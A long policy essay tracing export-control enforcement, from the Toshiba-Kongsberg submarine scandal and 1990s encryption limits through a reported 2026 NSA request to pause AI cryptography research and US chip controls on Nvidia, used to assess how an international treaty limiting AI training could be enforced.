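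A trade ban hurt the company much more. MITI barred it from trading with communist countries for a year, although it later lifted the ban for China. The ban cost the company an estimated $100 million or more, according to King's College London. If the company's profit margin was the same on those lost exports as on the $17 million sale, the ban would have deterred it only if it had expected at least a 17 per cent chance of punishment. It had little reason to expect a risk that high, given how long Kongsberg had been selling forbidden controllers. The parent company's chairman and president also resigned, though Toshiba maintained that it had not known about the sale.

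Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company and barred those involved from working for Kongsberg again. Police at first charged only the British sales manager who had signed the false application. Others escaped prosecution because Norway's two-year time limit had passed. King's College London reports that Kongsberg's links to the state made investigators reluctant to investigate further, but police collected 10,000 pages of documents and charged more people after Congress threatened sanctions.

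### How Congress narrowed the sanctions

On 30 June 1987 the US Senate backed a proposal by Senator Jake Garn to ban imports from Toshiba, Kongsberg and all their subsidiaries for two to five years. The proposal would also have excluded them from government contracts, with exceptions for some military needs. Estimates of Toshiba's annual American sales ranged from $2.3 billion to $4 billion, so even a two-year ban could have cost it sales worth hundreds of times the price of the machines.

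Toshiba hired a team of Washington lobbyists and published apologies in dozens of newspapers. Japan's trade minister made an emergency trip to Washington, and Norway sent Holst to lobby Congress. Toshiba's American customers, including IBM, General Electric, AT&T, Hewlett-Packard, Motorola and Xerox, also opposed the ban, warning that it could cost American businesses billions of dollars and eliminate thousands of jobs. Apple relied on Toshiba as the only supplier of a printer for its desktop publishing system.

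The Reagan administration also opposed the import ban, fearing that other countries would retaliate and that the allies would cooperate less in CoCom. The US Navy wanted Kongsberg's Penguin missiles, which had no American competitor.

The Los Angeles Times' *Japan said it believed that U.S. proposals* (1988) reports that in spring 1988 congressional negotiators agreed to bar Toshiba from government contracts for three years but to exclude only Toshiba Machine from the American market. In August, President Reagan signed the trade act containing the sanctions.

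The customers' lobbying probably mattered, because the negotiators removed the part of the ban that would have hurt the customers most. There was also a good legal argument for narrowing the ban. Wrubel points out that nobody had shown that the parent company knew about the sale, and American law does not usually punish a parent for what a subsidiary did without its knowledge.

The customers' role matters for AI because a government that banned a developer's models would also hurt every business that had built its products on them. A fine would hurt those businesses less, so they would have less reason to lobby against it.

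### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would need to spend $25–30 billion to make up for it. Another estimate put the cost of new tracking technology at $8 billion. Some American politicians claimed that the machines alone had cut the submarines' noise to a twentieth. They cited a noisy submarine that the Americans had followed to port and that came out much quieter.

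Wicken collects much evidence against such large claims. American naval leaders also credited better engines, hull shapes and coatings for the quieter submarines. The Oscar class, which one naval analyst rated quieter than older submarines, appeared in 1981, before the machines arrived. American shipyards still made propellers largely by hand, and experts in both countries seem to have agreed that Soviet workers could make quiet ones the same way. American officials disagreed about whether the propellers had become quieter before or after the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. The Tokyo District Court found no proof that the sale had harmed international peace and security.

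Both sides had an interest in how the damage from the sale was judged. The Pentagon office that publicised the sale was trying to stop Congress from loosening export controls, while Norway and Japan wanted lighter sanctions. The most convincing explanation came from the director of Norway's defence research institute, who had exchanged views with American experts. He argued that the machines mainly let the Soviet Union make good propellers faster, which mattered for a fleet of about 300 submarines. If so, the sale did real military damage, but the $30 billion estimate is probably much too high.

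### Why an ally hesitates to punish its own company

The two companies kept the money from the sale, which weakened the military position of the whole alliance, and above all the US Navy. King's College London reports damage estimates from $1 billion to $100 billion. Even the lowest is dozens of times what the companies earned, so they could still profit from a sale that badly harmed the alliance.

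Their governments faced a similar imbalance. Suppose a breach would cost the alliance $1 billion, and 5 per cent of this would fall on the country whose company is responsible. Preventing the breach is worth $50 million to that country's government. If enforcement would cost it $60 million in lost exports and political trouble, it will not enforce the rule, even though the alliance as a whole would gain $940 million. In the model's terms, V includes only the country's share of the benefit, but its government bears all of L.

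American pressure changed this calculation by giving Japan and Norway more to lose from inaction. The 1988 act went further by letting the United States sanction foreign companies for future breaches of CoCom's rules or sue them for damages. But Bown points out that such threats could weaken CoCom, because an ally that expects harsh penalties has more reason to veto new restrictions. The same problem could affect an AI agreement that needed every member's consent to update its limits.

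### Enforcement after the scandal

Of the four conditions, the one requiring breaches to be visible had failed most obviously, since CoCom learned of the sale only through an insider. Japan increased its licensing staff from 40 to 103, by Nomos Corporation's count, and about 2,200 companies set up internal compliance programmes. Norway planned to hire about 50 per cent more licensing staff and carry out random checks inside companies. These changes made it riskier to submit false papers, but the governments still relied heavily on companies to police themselves.

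Penalties had also been too small and too easy to escape. Japan gave its trade ministry clear authority to restrict exports for security reasons, raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five and the maximum trade ban from one year to three, and extended the time limit for prosecution by two years. Norway's government promised to make breaking CoCom's rules a crime and proposed extending its time limit for prosecution from two years to ten. Japanese courts remained lenient at first. The National Academies' *Punishment of Foreign Exchange Law COCOM-related Export Violations* (1990) lists five cases with fines of between 200,000 and 5 million yen, and all the prison sentences were suspended. Most of those offences predated the new law, so they are weak evidence of how severely courts would apply it.

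The third condition, that companies could not profit by leaving, was easier to meet. Neither company needed to move abroad, because it could make the forbidden sale from home, and a heavy machinery factory is hard to move. The goods were much easier to move, since exporters could send them through Sweden, Austria or Switzerland, which did not belong to CoCom.

Japan and Norway accepted the political difficulty of enforcing the controls only when the United States threatened their trade and their relations with it. That pressure depended on a common enemy. After the Soviet Union collapsed, CoCom's members disbanded it in 1994, and two years later a larger group of countries, including Russia, set up the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement to succeed it.

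## Encryption export controls and the request to pause cryptography research

CoCom's members used export licences to try to control goods as large as a two-storey milling machine. In the 1990s the United States applied the same kind of licensing to encryption software, which anyone could send abroad over a telephone line. Most American companies obeyed, but several found legal ways to sell strong encryption from other countries. In 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, reportedly asked AI companies to pause research that might break the encryption the internet depends on.

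### Keys and codebreakers

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number whose length is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of values an eavesdropper might have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A computer that could try them all in one second would need about 18 hours to try every 56-bit key and about ten billion billion years to try every 128-bit key.

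These figures are for ciphers in which both sides share one secret key. Public-key systems such as RSA, which let strangers set up a secure connection, need much longer keys because an attacker has faster methods than guessing the key. Breaking RSA means finding the two prime numbers multiplied together to make the key, and mathematicians have gradually got better at that.

Codebreaking helped the Allies win the Second World War, and the American government kept the subject to itself afterwards. Until the 1970s, cryptography was largely confined to the NSA, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Then academics published the first public-key methods, and banks and software companies began to want encryption for their customers.

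Dorothy Denning's survey *Encryption Policy and Market Trends* traces encryption policy to the conflict between code making and code breaking. A strong cipher that protected an American bank from spies could also stop the NSA from reading a foreign ministry's messages. The US government therefore let Americans use any encryption at home but put strong encryption on the US Munitions List, alongside tanks and missiles, so companies needed a State Department licence to export it.

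### The 40-bit limit and the Clipper chip

In 1992 the government agreed with the software industry's trade association to approve mass-market products quickly if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. Anything stronger generally stayed on the Munitions List, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. Netscape, whose browser dominated the early web, made a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everybody else. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message from the 40-bit version in eight days using idle time on about 120 workstations and two larger computers, and the NSA could presumably do it much faster.

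In April 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip as a way out of the conflict. The chip would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key, using a cipher the NSA had designed. Each chip also had its own built-in key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy of that key. Investigators with legal authority to tap a phone could get both halves and listen in. Companies could export the chip because the NSA would still be able to decrypt the calls.

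Buying the Clipper chip was voluntary, and the government was almost the only buyer. Foreign customers had an obvious reason to avoid a phone whose keys the US government held. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed how to get around the government's access. The chip transmitted a block of data that investigators needed to identify its key, but the check on that block was only 16 bits long. A user could try about 65,000 fake blocks, find one that passed, and then use the chip's encryption without investigators being able to identify the key.

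### A program printed as a book

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email with a 128-bit key, in June 1991. Copies soon spread abroad. In 1993 the US Customs Service began a criminal investigation into whether he had exported a munition without a licence, a crime that could have sent him to prison for years. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why.

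Meanwhile, MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book. Officials had ruled in 1994 that a cryptography textbook could be exported freely but that a diskette of the programs printed in it was a "defense article". Zimmermann's company used this distinction in 1997 by printing version 5.0 on more than 6,000 pages. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages, corrected the errors and built a legal international version.

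Daniel Bernstein challenged the distinction in court. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that the First Amendment bars officials from requiring a licence to publish it. A federal judge agreed, and in May 1999 an appeals court upheld her ruling by two votes to one. The appeals court then withdrew its decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. Another federal court had ruled against Philip Karn, the engineer who had asked about the diskette.

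The courts therefore never settled whether the controls were constitutional. An AI treaty that stopped American developers from publishing research or code would probably face the same challenge. A limit on training runs should be easier to defend, because running a data centre is not obviously a form of speech.

### Longer keys in return for key recovery

In May 1996 a sixteen-member panel of the National Research Council reported to Congress that policy should "promote and encourage the widespread use of cryptography". The panel recommended that Washington progressively relax export controls, without abolishing them, and make products with 56-bit keys easy to export, according to an annotated mailing-list copy of its findings, *New US national crypto policy study released*.

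In late 1996 the administration adopted the 56-bit figure and moved civilian encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. For the next two years a company could export 56-bit products only if it submitted a plan to build key recovery into later ones. Key recovery works much like Clipper, except that a company or another private body can hold the spare key. Products that already had key recovery could be exported with keys of any length after a single review.

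IBM and ten other companies, including Apple, Hewlett-Packard, RSA Data Security and Sun Microsystems, formed an alliance in October 1996 to develop key recovery. Digital Equipment, Cylink and Trusted Information Systems were among the first to win approval under the new rules. These companies gained immediate access to foreign customers in exchange for a promise about future products.

IBM's subsidiary Lotus had already made its own bargain. The international edition of Lotus Notes, an office email system, had a 64-bit key, but the program attached 24 of those bits to each message in a form that only the NSA could read. The NSA therefore had to guess only 40 bits, which was about 17 million times easier than guessing all 64, as anyone else would have to. In 1997 the Swedish press reported that members of Sweden's parliament and tax officials had been using the program.

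### Selling strong encryption from abroad

Other American companies looked for foreign programmers. A foreign company could write strong encryption and sell it under its own country's law, as long as no American gave it code or technical help.

C2Net, a small company in Oakland, California, had programmers overseas write the encryption for its web server, Stronghold, and supplied foreign customers from outside the United States. It also sold customers a way around the 40-bit export limit, which Netscape had obeyed. This program, SafePassage, ran alongside a 40-bit export browser and gave the user a 128-bit connection.

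Sun Microsystems, a computer maker much larger than C2Net, tried something similar with Elvis+, a Russian company run by former Soviet space scientists. Sun owned about a tenth of it. In May 1997 Sun announced that it would sell strong encryption software that Elvis+ had written from specifications Sun had published on the internet. Sun delayed the product while the Commerce Department investigated whether Sun had also helped Elvis+ privately. Sun needed the department's goodwill for many other exports, so it had more to lose from a quarrel than C2Net did.

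RSA Data Security, which held the American patent on the RSA method, opened a subsidiary in Brisbane in January 1999. It hired Eric Young and Tim Hudson, two Australians who had written a popular free encryption library without American help. The Australian staff could then develop 128-bit products for the world market without involving RSA's American engineers.

These companies kept their headquarters and most of their staff in the United States, kept their American customers, and moved abroad only the work that the law restricted, so moving cost them very little. Sun and RSA had also joined the key recovery alliance, which shows that a company could cooperate with the government without giving up its other options.

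### Wassenaar and the end of the limits

If American companies could sell from Russia or Australia, the controls would not work unless other governments adopted them too. The US government pursued this through the Wassenaar Arrangement, the successor to CoCom. In December 1998 its 33 members agreed to control encryption with keys longer than 56 bits, or 64 bits for mass-market products. The GILC, a coalition of civil liberties groups, found in its survey *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999) that most countries had been relaxing their controls, and worried that the new agreement might reverse this.

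The agreement was weaker than it looked. Each member wrote and enforced its own rules, and unlike CoCom's members, none could veto another's sales. Free software that anyone could download stayed exempt. Israel, which had a strong encryption industry, was not a member. The chosen limit was already out of date, because in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

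In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997 (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, 1999). At least 167 of them used strong ciphers that American companies could not freely export. The researchers concluded that development abroad was "expanding to additional countries".

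The count of 805 products shows that a foreign customer who wanted strong encryption had plenty of choice. It does not measure how many people used the products, and some probably sold very little. Balenson also worked for Network Associates, which sold encryption and wanted the controls gone.

Congress was also losing patience with the controls. In 1999 more than 250 members of the House of Representatives sponsored a bill to free most encryption exports, and committees in both houses approved bills on encryption exports. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that none of these bills went any further, but they showed that the limits were becoming harder to defend politically. Software companies and privacy campaigners, who are not usually allies, both opposed the limits.

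The administration announced in September 1999 that it would relax the controls, and new rules followed on 14 January 2000. Companies could export mass-market encryption of any strength to most customers. According to the Commerce Department's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government kept a review of products before sale, reports after export, and a licensing process for sales to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern. Foreign competition, Bernstein's case and pressure from Congress all reached a critical point within a few months, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

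The controls failed mainly on the last two of the four conditions. The government could easily see what a company like Netscape was selling, and the threat of prison was enough to make it comply. But moving the restricted work abroad was cheap, and by 1999 the controls were probably doing the administration more political harm than it thought they were worth. The controls failed on the first two conditions only for people like the users who copied PGP. They left no customs records and had no export business to lose.

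### What the controls delayed

Export controls weakened the encryption that most web users outside the United States had for most of the 1990s, although people often conclude from this history that controls on software always fail. The controls did not keep strong encryption from anyone determined to have it, since PGP was available abroad from 1991. But most people use whatever comes with their computer, which for these users meant an American browser limited to 40-bit encryption. American companies dominated the market so thoroughly that a rule about their default settings affected millions of people who had never heard of it.

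How much the NSA gained from this is classified. The controls probably worked least well on the most important targets, because a foreign army or a careful terrorist would have been among the first to get better encryption. The Swedish parliament's experience suggests that many other people of interest to intelligence agencies were not careful. A delay of several years may have been very useful to an intelligence agency, even though the controls eventually failed.

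The delay also left a security flaw that nobody noticed until 2015. Web servers in the 1990s had to support weak export keys so that foreign browsers could connect, and many still accepted those keys long after the law had changed. In March 2015 researchers published an attack called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website could trick both into using a 512-bit RSA key, the old export limit, and then break it in a few hours with about $100 of rented computing. More than a third of encrypted websites were vulnerable, including the NSA's own.

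Two months later another team described Logjam, a similar attack on a different method of agreeing on keys. Governments had designed the underlying weakness for their own codebreakers, but fifteen years later a student could exploit it. The attack affected about 8 per cent of the million most popular websites, and after a week of preparation the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute.

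The history of encryption is a poor guide to limits on AI training. Zimmermann wrote PGP on his own computer, and its source code could be exported as a printed book. RSA needed only two programmers to start again in Brisbane. A frontier AI developer needs large data centres, which, like warships, are physical assets that cannot be quickly rebuilt in another country.

A trained model is harder to control because its weights are a file. A trillion weights at one byte each would fit on a drive the size of a pack of cards. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download it, and a government has little chance of recalling it, just as the Customs Service had little chance of recalling PGP. A treaty would therefore do better to limit training than to try to stop existing models from spreading, although running a model for millions of users would still take many chips.

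### The NSA's request

In July 2026 Anthropic published two new cryptographic attacks that its researchers had found with its model Claude. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one that greatly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

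*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The Trump administration asked them to pause the research. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work.

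The New York Times revealed the request on 3 December. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the NSA wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to halt the research and confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. A day earlier, the NSA had publicly called for national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that eight technology companies signed a statement the same day urging everyone else to move quickly as well.

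In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had reported them to the government. They wrote that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the official post-quantum standards. They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, but pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs". Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads this as pushing back against limits on their research.

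It is less clear whether the companies stopped. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two anonymous sources who said all three had paused, Anthropic since October and Google since November. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. The reports would be consistent if the companies stopped looking for new attacks but kept testing what each model could do before release, a practice the joint statement defends. Neither company has said that this happened.

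The NSA is also considering permanent rules. The sources told Reuters that these could require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, let the NSA see significant findings first, and limit what commercial users can do. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be legally binding or who would enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make such decisions about codebreaking.

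### The precedent of 1980

The NSA has made a similar request before. In the late 1970s academics were publishing work the agency would have preferred to keep secret. In 1977 an NSA employee wrote to an engineering society to warn that its conferences might break the arms export rules. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device that George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, was trying to patent, but it lifted the order after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then proposed a compromise, and a committee of academics and officials worked out the details in 1980 and 1981. Researchers could send their papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask them to change or withhold passages. Davida sat on the committee and dissented from its decision.

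Authors were free to refuse, so the system depended on goodwill. Its limits became obvious in 1989, when the NSA persuaded Xerox not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on new ciphers. Someone passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. The government took no action against him.

The 2026 request restricts research at an earlier stage than Inman's system, which let academics investigate whatever they liked and delayed only publication. A pause prevents the discovery itself. The pause should also be easier to enforce. In 1980 there were dozens of universities to watch, and a professor could ignore the NSA with little consequence. Only a few companies have the best AI models, and VandeHei reports that the administration has already rejected or pulled back several unreleased ones. A company that wants its next model approved has a good reason to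 agree to a voluntary request.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) that slowing cryptography research is a mistake. People trust a cipher because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. She does welcome an older kind of restraint, coordination over what to disclose and when, since defenders may need time to replace a weak cipher. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but cryptographers opposed slowing research long before AI companies existed.

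Her argument seems right over years but weaker over a few months. An attack takes a large model to find but perhaps only a few pages to write down, so a thief who stole those pages could use the attack without needing the model. A short pause leaves less to steal while banks and governments replace their old systems. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027. But one of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If that gap applies to cryptography, the pause has used up about two thirds of it. Foreign laboratories may then find the same weaknesses independently, and American defenders will have lost the chance to find them first.

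### How much the pause reveals about government control

If the sources are right, three competing companies stopped a line of research at the government's request, without any published law or penalty. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes Washington could make its companies keep a treaty. But the companies had little to lose by agreeing, because they don't sell attacks on encryption, just as American chemical companies did not sell nerve gas. They would lose far more by stopping work on their next general model.

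One purpose of the pause was to keep an advantage from China, and it was not a promise to a rival. The public learned of it from anonymous officials and insiders, weeks or months after it began. A secret halt cannot reassure another government, even if the companies keep it faithfully. Beijing has no way to check whether the companies stopped the work or moved it into the small team that the NSA wanted to supervise, and moving it there would be worse for China than open research.

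The proposed clearances could give some researchers a reason to leave. American AI companies employ many foreign experts, and one of Reuters' sources said that some cryptographers might lose access to their own work if it were classified. In the 1990s, researchers who left could have continued their work from Brisbane or Moscow with an ordinary computer, but now they would also need access to a model as good as the one they had left behind.

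## AI chip export controls and Nvidia

Since October 2022 the United States has used export licences to limit which AI chips reach China. The rules mainly affect Nvidia, the Californian company that designs most of the chips used to train frontier models. Nvidia repeatedly designed new chips to fall just below the limits, while smugglers moved restricted chips through third countries. China never agreed to these controls, so they show only whether Washington can make a powerful company give up sales it wants.

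### Why governments start with chips

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. A government can count these chips, and they fill buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Very few companies can make the chips. Nvidia relies on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture its designs, and TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. A government that controls any of these steps can slow an AI developer without reading its code or knowing what it is training.

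American law also reaches chips made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made chip can need an American licence if its makers used certain American technology or tools, as nearly every advanced chip factory does. In the 1990s RSA could avoid the encryption controls by hiring two programmers in Brisbane, but the licence requirement would still apply to Nvidia's chips if the company moved its designers there.

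The controls work slowly, however. They stop only future deliveries, and a country keeps the chips it already has.

### The limits and the chips designed to fit them

The first rule, of 7 October 2022, covered a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 could perform 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gave it a score of 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

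Nvidia could legally sell a chip to China if it fell below either threshold. In November 2022 it offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power as the A100 but slower links between chips. In March 2023 it followed with the H800, a version of the newer H100. The H800's processing score was about 15,800, more than three times the threshold, but it was legal because its links were slow. Slow links make it harder to train one model across many chips, though good engineers can partly work around them. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, which came close to the best American models when it was released in December 2024.

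The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap a year after the first rule with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new rule dropped the test of link speed, so any data centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more needed a licence. It also added a measure called performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop companies from replacing one large chip with several small ones. Exporters of most chips that scored between 2,400 and 4,800 had to notify the government, which, according to the National Law Review, then had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence.

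Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, 1.3 per cent under the lower limit. Its density was about 2.9, below the limit of 3.2 for a chip with its score. It was poor for training, but it had more and faster memory than the H100. That made it good at running finished models, which depends heavily on how quickly a chip can read its memory.

| Chip | Sold to China from | What Nvidia changed | What the government did |
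|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | November 2022 | Links cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second | Required a licence from October 2023 |
| H800 | March 2023 | Links cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second | Required a licence from October 2023 |
| H20 | Early 2024 | Score cut from about 15,800 to 2,368 | Required a licence from April 2025, then agreed to grant licences that summer |
| H200 | Licensed in 2026 | Nothing | Dropped the presumption of denial in January 2026 |

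### From a ban to a share of the revenue

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even the H20. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips and orders it could no longer use. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met the president, the government said it would grant the licences. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales.

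By then Beijing was discouraging the purchases. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained hidden tracking or shutdown features, citing proposals in the US Congress to require them. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and the US government's share of that would have been $7.5 million.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the US government received a 25 per cent share. The chip's processing score is nearly seven times the H20's. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Nvidia could ship China no more than half as many H200s as it sold in the United States. It also had to send the chips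 through the United States for testing, where the government would collect its share through a 25 per cent import tariff.

According to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026), Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or as many as 750,000 in total. At an illustrative price of $30,000 per chip, selling all of them would bring in $22.5 billion and the government would receive about $5.6 billion, so it would lose revenue by enforcing a stricter limit. But in July an American trade official said that very few had shipped, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them.

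### Nvidia's case for selling to China

Huang has argued for years that the controls help Chinese chipmakers. Hanson (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* that Huang, in his opening statement to two House committees on 1 December 2026, warned that restricting American suppliers could give competitors such as Huawei a protected home market. Most AI developers write software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and would have to redo much of it to use other chips. If Chinese developers had to switch to Huawei, they would improve Huawei's platform, which Huawei could then sell to the rest of the world. Nvidia also says that its sales abroad pay for research that keeps the United States ahead.

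The research argument is weak. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia had sales of $130.5 billion, including about $17 billion from China. It spent $12.9 billion on research and made a profit of $72.9 billion. Even if all its sales in China had been profit, Nvidia could have lost them, kept its research budget and still earned more than $55 billion.

Nvidia's argument about dependence is harder to judge because its strength depends on how many good chips Huawei can make. If Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand, every Nvidia chip sold adds to the computing power of Chinese developers. Nvidia's case gets stronger as Huawei improves, because each sale then adds less computing power and is more likely to take a customer from Huawei. The controls have caused shortages, and so far they seem to have deprived Chinese developers of a lot of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024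 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

Beijing's decision to block the H200 also weakens Nvidia's case for exports, because American permission to sell will not keep China dependent on American chips if the Chinese government protects Huawei's home market anyway. Nvidia could reply that Beijing was reacting to an unreliable supplier, since Washington banned and then allowed the H20 within four months. That may well be true, but Nvidia has still lost the customers.

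In his written statement to the Senate two days later, Huang said that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics". He left out the warnings about Huawei.

### Lobbying over the chip bills

Nvidia spent well under $1 million on lobbying the federal government in 2024 and several million in 2025. One of its main targets was the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and other restricted countries. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill, which often carries unrelated proposals. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied against it in person, and negotiators left it out of the final bill in December 2025.

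Nvidia probably helped to defeat the proposed rule, but White House officials also opposed it. Amazon and Microsoft, which buy huge numbers of Nvidia's chips, supported the rule because it would have given them priority in buying them. In the model's terms, their lobbying reduced the political cost of a stricter rule, while Nvidia's raised it. AI developers and their main supplier might disagree in a similar way over a treaty that restricted chip exports but not AI training in the United States.

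More bills followed in 2026. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a House-passed bill that would extend export controls to chips that foreigners use remotely. Proposals in the Senate would let Congress review licences for sales to China and have the Commerce Department track chips. Hanson reports that some of these proposals could become part of the year-end defence package, but Congress had not decided as of early December.

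Nvidia has less support in Congress than it had a year earlier. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asks whether companies can be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight". The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accuses Huang of endangering national security for profit and asks why the government let him do so.

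### How the Netherlands and Japan joined

The 2022 rule also restricted exports of the tools used to make advanced chips. American toolmakers lost sales immediately, and Lam Research expected the controls to cost it $2–2.5 billion in 2023. But ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could still sell many advanced machines to the same Chinese factories. If they had replaced the lost American sales, the United States would have hurt its own companies without slowing China much. It had feared the same outcome with French presses in the 1970s.

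The United States could put pressure on both the Dutch and Japanese governments. ASML's machines contain American parts, including a light source made in San Diego, so the United States could threaten to apply its own licensing rules to them. It had already persuaded the Dutch government in 2019 not to let ASML ship its most advanced machines to China. In January 2023 the three governments reached an unpublished agreement. Japan began requiring licences to export 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands restricted more of ASML's machines from September.

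The companies risked losing substantial sales. China accounted for about 14 per cent of ASML's sales in 2022, and about 44 per cent of Tokyo Electron's in the year to March 2024. Their Chinese business grew after the agreement, because the rules did not cover older tools and Chinese factories bought as many of them as they could. ASML's sales to China rose from about €2.9 billion in 2022 to €10.2 billion in 2024, equivalent to nearly 1 per cent of Dutch national output. A total ban would have been much harder for the Dutch government to accept.

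Japan and the Netherlands also benefited from writing their own rules. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended American controls to more foreign-made tools, but exempted exports from both countries because they had comparable controls. The exemption rewarded them for cooperating, as the chemical weapons treaty rewarded its members with continued trade. This cooperation may not satisfy Congress, since one Senate bill would compel both countries to match American limits fully.

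### Computing in third countries

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may be able to use one abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, trained a model in a data centre there and taken the results home. This was probably legal, because American rules required a licence to ship an advanced chip to China but generally not to rent its computing power to a Chinese customer over the internet.

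In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to control where AI chips went worldwide, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Close allies could buy freely, while most other countries faced a cap. Nvidia and many of the countries objected strongly. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and for the next year and a half it was unclear which older requirements still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

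The Gulf states benefited most visibly from the change. Since 2023 they had needed American licences for advanced chips, partly because Washington worried about their ties to China. In May 2025 Trump visited the region and backed a huge data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI as one of its users. The United Arab Emirates was reportedly to receive up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved much smaller amounts, the equivalent of up to 35,000 of the newest chips each for G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one.

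Approving the chips in small batches lets Washington withhold later batches if something goes wrong, but Washington cannot easily recover chips already delivered. This affects the third condition, that companies must not profit by leaving. A treaty limiting training would be harder to enforce on an American developer with a large data centre in Abu Dhabi, because the developer could move its training there and keep its headquarters in California.

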